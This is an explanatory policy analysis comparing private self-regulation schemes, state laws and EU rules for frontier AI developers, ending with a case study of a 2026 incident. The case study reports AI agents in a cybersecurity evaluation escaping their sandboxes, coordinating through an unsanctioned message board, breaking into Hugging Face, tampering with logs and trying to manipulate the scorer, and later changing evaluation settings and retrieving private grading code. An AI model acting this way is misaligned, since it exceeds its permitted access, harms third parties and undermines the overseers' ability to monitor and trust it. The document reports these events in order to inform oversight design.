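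Courts judge genuine standard-setting under the "rule of reason". A challenger has to show that the group has market power and that its standard limits competition on price or quality. An organization that covers a whole industry usually has market power, so the case depends on how it behaved. In a dispute over commercial refrigerators, the court said that a rejected manufacturer must show that the organization discriminated against it or acted in a way that was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable overall. Members may also agree not to use a product that the organization has found unsafe.

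Courts are much more hostile to what lawyers call a naked agreement, one that restrains competition without serving a wider legitimate project. An example would be three AI developers agreeing not to release new models before October. Hovenkamp thinks such an agreement to slow innovation would be unlikely to work, because rivals would choose the pace that made them the most money. He allows that a sufficiently grave threat might change judges' minds, but past cases are not encouraging. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay smog-reducing equipment, and they settled by promising not to do so. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings.

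The developers would face less legal risk if they agreed that each would release a model only once it had passed a published test run by an independent party. A developer whose model passed in August could then release it in August, and the test would delay only the models that failed.

Exclusion becomes illegal when competitors corrupt the process. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. Plastic lost 394 to 390, and the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable. In another case, people connected with a competitor got an engineering society to declare a company's boiler safety device unsafe, and the society itself was liable. An AI body could reduce this risk by keeping members' employees out of decisions about a rival's model.

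Public supervision also gives some protection from antitrust suits. The New York Stock Exchange had made its members cut off a broker's private telephone lines without a hearing, and in 1963 the Supreme Court let the broker sue because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC oversaw them. Thomas wants Congress to explicitly exempt AI safety coordination from antitrust law. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which can shield voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust liability.

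### Liability and safe harbors

A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. Following the industry's usual practice is generally not a complete defense. In 1932, a federal appeals court ruled on tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios that could have warned them, but the court held that an entire industry might be behind the times. Boeing's FAA certificate did not protect it from victims' claims either, and in 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash.

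Some proposals would give AI developers a safe harbor, or legal protection, if they pass an audit and are certified. Whether this makes them more careful depends on how much they would expect to pay without it. Suppose a developer's model has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected harm of $50 million. An auditor requires one precaution, which costs $10 million and reduces the expected harm by $20 million. A second precaution has the same cost and benefit, but the auditor doesn't require it. The safe harbor protects a certified developer from all liability.

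| Share of the damage the developer expects to pay | Without a safe harbor | With a safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No precautions; expected harm $50 million | No precautions; $50 million |
| 30% | No precautions; $50 million | Required precaution only; $30 million |
| 60% | Both precautions; $10 million | Required precaution only; $30 million |

At 30%, the developer expects to pay $15 million if it does nothing. Each precaution would save it only $6 million, so neither is worth taking without the safe harbor. With the safe harbor, spending $10 million removes the whole $15 million, so the developer takes more care. At 60%, the safe harbor leads to less care, because the developer no longer gains anything from the second precaution. At 10%, the threat of a lawsuit is too small to make the protection worth buying.

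Victims of an AI accident may struggle to prove which model caused it, or may find that the developer can't pay. Liability on its own could therefore be weak, which is the best argument for a safe harbor. A law could limit that protection by treating certification as evidence of care that a victim may rebut. It could also withdraw the protection from a developer that hid information from the auditor, and leave the developer liable for dangers that it knew about and the audit didn't cover. These limits would leave the developer some reason to look for further precautions.

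### Slow, captured and political agencies

Supporters of private oversight can fairly object that critics compare real industry bodies with ideal public ones. Officials with public salaries and powers have also disregarded their own staff. The SEC ignored its examiners' warnings about Stanford. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including on how well the plane's rudder cables would survive an engine failure.

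The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 are evidence for both sides. On June 12 the department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). No AI industry body could have forced a leading developer to withdraw its models. The lost sales were also a large penalty. Anthropic's $11.5 billion quarter works out to about $2.4 billion in sales over 19 days. If the two models accounted for only a tenth of that, the company would have lost $240 million, or 240 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

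But the Commerce Department was using a tool designed to control what foreigners can buy, and it had no settled procedure for deciding whether a model was safe. Informal negotiations ended the restrictions, Thomas reports, and by late July even the government seemed to think improvising was not working. The Defense Department had already tried to exclude Anthropic as a supplier in a dispute over surveillance and weapons. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the Commerce Department, but outsiders had no written standard to check the decision against. Thomas would nevertheless put the SRO's supervisor in the Commerce Department, because the government's main AI testing center is already there.

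The episode shows that the state can impose a severe penalty, which makes its threats more believable. It is weaker evidence that those threats would make developers careful. Suppose a suspension costs a developer $1 billion, and the chance of one is 30% for a careless developer and 20% for a careful one. Being careful then saves a developer only $100 million on average, because most of the risk remains either way. If a published standard and a right of appeal cut the careful developer's chance to 2%, being careful would save $280 million.

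## The schemes for frontier AI developers, tested against the conditions

The experience of brokers, chemical makers, browser makers and pollution auditors supports six conditions for relying on private oversight:

- Developers can't escape the scheme by leaving it or refusing to join.
- The industry can't set the rules alone.
- Developers can't select the evidence that the overseer sees.
- Developers don't choose their own auditors.
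- Breaking a rule costs a developer more, on average, than it gains.
- A public body can correct the scheme, including when it is too lenient.

In December 2026 no American scheme met all six conditions. The most ambitious were still proposals, and those that companies or states had adopted carried small penalties or none.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis proposes the best-known plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would start by voluntarily giving a new standards body up to 30 days to test each frontier model before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would also work with developers to fix serious weaknesses found after release.

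A model would count as a frontier model if it scored above a threshold on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. State laws instead use the amount of computing that went into training. If a developer found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing, the model might fall below a computing limit but would still score highly on a benchmark. But a developer could tune a model to score just under the benchmark threshold, so the body would need a way to check suspiciously low scores.

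The plan does fairly well on the condition about rules. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

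Membership is the scheme's weak point at the start, because any developer could refuse to join during the voluntary phase. Hassabis doesn't name anyone who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. Developers would help design the tests, so they could delay that decision by finding fault with the tests. The compulsory phase would be much stronger, because losing the American market would cost a developer far more than any fine in current state law.

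Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios. His plan and Hassabis's both cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Hassabis's trial period would prevent an untried test from blocking a safe model, but Amodei's agency could stop a dangerous one while the testers were still learning their job. Amodei's plan seems safer for biological risks, provided that a developer can appeal quickly, because a delay of a few weeks is easier to undo than an epidemic.

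Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman praised the idea, and Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described growing support for it. But the plan needed help from the government, which didn't provide it.

### The Treasury plan and why it stalled

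The plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop would have created an AI regulator reporting to the SEC. It would also have given financial companies a part in setting safety standards, as Claims Journal reported in July. Banks worry about AI models that can break into their systems, so they would have had reason to resist rules that were too easy on developers. They would have had much less reason to press for tests of biological risks or to protect people who weren't their customers.

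Officials had not settled the details that matter most for the six conditions: which tests the regulator would use, how it would pay for them and what the SEC would do. The SEC has long experience of supervising an SRO but none of judging AI models. Its usual powers over public companies would also have had limited reach, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held at the time.

Opponents argued that the country couldn't risk slowing down. The plan became public in the same week as Kimi K3, a Chinese model that rivaled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models. Foreign competition is a problem for any American scheme. A US rule could stop American cloud companies from hosting an untested Chinese model,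 but it couldn't stop people from downloading the weights.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation, and the draft executive order stalled. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

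In an article the Council on Foreign Relations published in July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote that a body reporting to the SEC could work if its designers first solved some problems. One was that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets, whereas FINRA's examinations don't produce military secrets. Another was that developers currently grant access one release at a time and can withdraw it whenever they like.

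Nguyen and colleagues also doubted that allied governments would accept standards from an American body funded by the industry. They recommended that only donors or governments with no stake in the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested", and that developers be allowed to pay for shared testing equipment. This would remove the most direct financial influence over the rules, but developers would still have influence because they employ most of the experts, so the body would also need its own staff.

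### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planners tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Unlike Hassabis's plan, theirs gave the government no role.

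The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should keep their existing promises, and certify auditors. The working group disagreed about whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but several members thought the center had too few resources. 李 reports that the planners had not settled how the authority and the center would divide the work.

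They had not settled membership either. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face evaluation at first, though they might later if their models crossed a threshold. This gap is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme, because a member that delays a release for testing could lose business to a company outside the scheme. Some people in the industry worried instead that the founders would write standards that kept open-source competitors out of the market.

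The working group had discussed prominent outsiders for the top jobs, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. A respected chief executive could not make a developer hand over a model, though she could embarrass it by resigning in protest. Her employers would also include the companies she was supposed to restrain.

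The power to certify auditors needs particular care, because auditors who could lose their certificates for annoying the founders would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. A public agency could reduce this danger by hearing appeals from auditors who lost their certificates.

Supporters can point out that the government asked the companies to act first, and that a voluntary rulebook could save time if Congress later made it compulsory. Critics doubt that the companies would accept compulsory rules. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants safeguards to ensure that developers' decisions serve the public interest. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute would accept self-regulation only as one part of a wider public system. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough. Someone who had worked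 with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about a risk by founding another organization.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

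1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

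The accord covers more than Hassabis's release test because it applies during training. It also includes Meta, which the planners of the Standards Authority expected to leave out at first. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and the companies can withdraw. Trump described it as morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Companies only partly kept their 2023 promises to the White House, which also set no penalty for breaking them.

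The board committee could make the accord a little stronger than it looks, because shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings about a central safety risk. Boeing's directors settled such a case over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021, and insurers paid. A committee that received written reports of AI agents escaping their test environments would find it harder to claim ignorance. However, these suits protect shareholders, so a risk that endangered everybody else while making the company money might never lead to one.

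In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) discussed a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading developers that appears to be the same agreement under another name. Writing for the Cato Institute, he called it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. According to the accord itself, laws might eventually make sense.

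### California's optional auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. An early version would have let the state's Attorney General license private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later dropped that protection. In August they also dropped a proposed state commission and minimum safety standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the August amendments.

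The final law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria for recognizing independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 1, 2028. The agency must consider whether an organization has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest, and must create a procedure for withdrawing recognition. But developers don't have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A developer that does hire an IVO can choose which one and pay it market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

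An audit now counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the case. This is close to the limited protection that would preserve a developer's reason to look for further precautions. It also gives a careful developer some reason to volunteer for an audit. But the law is weakest for careless developers, who can decline an audit even though they are the ones for whom it would be most useful.

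A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can audit the internal controls and systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. The software association opposed the bills, arguing that separate state rules were premature while national and international standards were still developing. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom also called for federal regulation when he signed the bills.

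*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. The law could produce competent auditors, but another law would have to create demand for them.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois created that demand two months earlier, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Starting in 2028, the law requires annual outside audits of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

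The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly requires it to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. The developer writes the framework, so an auditor could give a favorable report to a company that faithfully followed a weak one. The law does require an assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the people responsible for safety have real authority.

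Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, but developers can make them read it on the premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, but the developer still selects and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms will qualify at first, because accountants tend to lack technical knowledge and AI researchers tend to lack formal audit experience. A shortage might make auditors more independent, since a good one could easily replace a lost client.

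The state receives a redacted copy of the audit. Redaction makes sense for the public version, but the Attorney General may need the parts the developer removed to decide whether to sue. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys the model and for five years afterward, so the state could presumably demand it during an investigation, though it would first need a reason to open one.

The fines have the same weakness as California's. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The most a developer could be fined for four proven violations is $10 million, which OpenAI was earning in a little over two hours by August 2026.

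Under one clause of the Illinois law, a developer can comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the state agency finds its standards substantially equivalent. The Standards Authority's rules wouldn't qualify on their own, because a private body would have written them. If a federal agency adopted them as guidance, Illinois would have to decide whether they were substantially equivalent to its own law.

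### Bills in Congress and the European alternative

Three federal proposals would give the government a much larger role, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. None of the three had become law by December 4, 2026.

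The European Union already has a public enforcer, the European Commission. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. A provider can avoid these duties only by keeping its models out of the European market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, testing a model itself or appointing experts to do so, restricting the model's sale in Europe and fining its provider.

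That satisfies most of the six conditions, though the fines may be too small to deter a fast-growing company. The power to restrict sales could make up for this if the Commission were willing to use it. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

| Scheme and status in December 2026 | Membership | Rules | Evidence | Auditors | Penalty | Public power |
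|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's plan: proposal | Voluntary, later compulsory for the US market | New body, with federal help | Models up to 30 days before release | Assist the body; selection not settled | Loss of the US market in the compulsory phase | Federal oversight; details not settled |
| Treasury plan: stalled | Not settled | AI and financial companies would help | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | SEC; role not settled |
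| Standards Authority: planned | Not settled | Founding developers | Outside tests and incident reports | Authority certifies them | Not set out | None |
| White House accord: signed | Six companies, voluntary | Short list of promises | Company monitoring and outside audit | Independent; selection not settled | None | None |
| Federal proposals: not law | Compulsory | New Commerce Department regulator; strictness varies | Government evaluations | Varies | Government could block a model | Strong |
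| California SB 813: law | Voluntary | State sets criteria for auditors only | Whatever the developer agrees to | Developer chooses and pays | None for developers | State can stop recognizing an auditor |
| Illinois SB 315: law, audits from 2028 | Compulsory for large developers | Statute and the developer's own framework | Audits, incident reports, quarterly risk summaries | Developer chooses and pays | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General can sue |
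| EU AI Act: in force | Compulsory for the EU market | Statute and a code of practice | Commission can demand documents and test models | Commission can appoint experts | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Strong |

### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a concrete test of these schemes. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. In its technical report, OpenAI described earlier trouble with Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for other programs to use. In May, agents had used it to communicate with one another in ways OpenAI didn't expect. In early July, agents compromised it and caused an outage.

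Agents then found another, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to share what they had learned, according to Greenblatt. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent that recognized the activity as malicious decided not to take part.

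Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16 without naming OpenAI. OpenAI came forward on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Five weeks later, OpenAI published its technical report on the same day that METR and Redwood Research published their outside findings. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described the findings and questions that OpenAI still hadn't answered.

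Both the company's logs and the outside investigation support this outline. How OpenAI learned that it had lost control is less certain. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarizes OpenAI's first account, which was that its own security team had noticed the strange activity, while Hugging Face had separately detected and stopped the attack on its servers. California alleges that OpenAI realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. A court may have to decide which account is right.

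The agents' aim is also partly inferred. OpenAI initially reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark, but METR and Redwood concluded that most seemed to want to learn how the evaluation was scored so they could get the scorer to accept their cheating. The investigators based this conclusion on the agents' actions and written reasoning, which are good evidence but may not reveal everything that drove the behavior.

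### Who would have had to report it

OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack eight days after the end of the week under investigation. Illinois's law gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. The deadline would have been July 16 if OpenAI knew enough on July 13, but July 21 if it first knew enough on July 18. Whether OpenAI would have broken such a rule therefore depends partly on who detected the attack, which is disputed.

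OpenAI might also have argued that it had nothing to report. Illinois counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tampering with logs might meet that test, but a developer's lawyers could reasonably disagree, and the developer would be the first to decide whether it did.

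Aviation has a broader rule. An American airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, if a plane's flight controls malfunction, even if the plane lands safely. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever an agent reached a system outside its test environment. It would produce more reports, some of them trivial, but an outsider might then have learned before the break-in that the agents had used Artifactory in early July.

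Hassabis's plan would probably have required no notice, because its tests take place shortly before release and this was an internal evaluation. The Standards Authority intends to write reporting rules, and OpenAI would have helped write them. Under the accord, reports go to the company's own board. SB 813 imposes no reporting duty on developers. The EU's reporting duty is wider, but the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers evaluations like this one.

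Hugging Face had the strongest reason to speak up, and it did. A scheme could use that incentive by letting victims report directly to the overseer, as brokers' customers can report to FINRA.

### What an overseer would have learned

The outside investigation was thorough for its length, and it happened only because OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI chose the week the investigation covered, which did not include the warnings in May and early July, so the public knows about those warnings mainly from the company.

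A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Greenblatt's post criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access that aviation investigators have, and laws to compel it after serious incidents. METR has proposed similar independent investigations. It also wants companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents, The Decoder reports.

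Among the American laws, Illinois's comes closest. An auditor could ask for the May records if they were reasonably necessary to judge whether OpenAI had followed its framework. But the audit might take place almost a year after the event, and the state would get a redacted version of it. Illinois also requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A summary covering April to June might have mentioned the agents' communication in May if OpenAI had recognized it as a warning. It is far from certain that OpenAI would have, since the behavior may have seemed merely odd at the time.

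Early reports would also have contained mistakes. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on July 27 and later corrected the attack's duration and its description of the stolen datasets. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account of an outside company's role on July 30, and that OpenAI revised its own account too. An overseer should therefore ask for a short notice within days and a full account later, without punishing honest errors in the notice.

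### What it would have cost OpenAI

By early December, no scheme had penalized OpenAI for the break-in. California's pending lawsuit could lead to a penalty, but it relies on general state law, which suggests that the state didn't think its AI statute was enough.

The Illinois law would punish a failure to report or a breach of OpenAI's own framework, but not the break-in itself. Suppose better isolation of its test agents would have cost OpenAI $20 million a year, mostly in slower research, and would have prevented one such break-in a year. A $1 million fine would not have justified that expense, but liability for all of Hugging Face's losses might have, if they exceeded $20 million. The SAFE AI Act would create such liability, and California's suit could have a similar effect if it succeeds.

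The private schemes offer even less. The accord has no penalty, and the Standards Authority had not set one out. Hassabis's plan calls for testing whether agents try to get around safeguards, and a model whose agents attack other systems might fail its test and lose access to the American market. But OpenAI could have retrained its model before submitting it, and the body might never have learned what happened in July.

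### Whether anyone could have stopped a repeat

A second break-in occurred on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the first. Five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The agents stayed inside the company this time, but the incident shows that OpenAI hadn't fully secured its evaluations after the first break-in.

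The accord is the only one of the eight schemes that directly addresses this problem, since it instructs companies to prevent their models from hacking other systems during training. If it had been in force, the internal checking team might have noticed the outage in early July and told the board committee. We can only guess whether the committee would have interrupted a valuable research program. Peach Bottom's managers received private warnings from INPO for years and did not change course until the government closed the plant.

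Most of the other schemes apply to a model's release. The EU can restrict sales, and Hassabis's body could eventually block a launch, but neither power clearly extends to an experiment inside a developer's data center. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would at least be there to observe such an experiment. California sued OpenAI four months after this incident, but it is asking the court to change the company's testing practices, which could prevent later incidents.

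The modest power to suspend OpenAI's agent evaluations for two weeks would have been enough in July. If someone outside the company had held that power and used it on July 6, after the Artifactory outage, the suspension would have covered both the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion of July 19.
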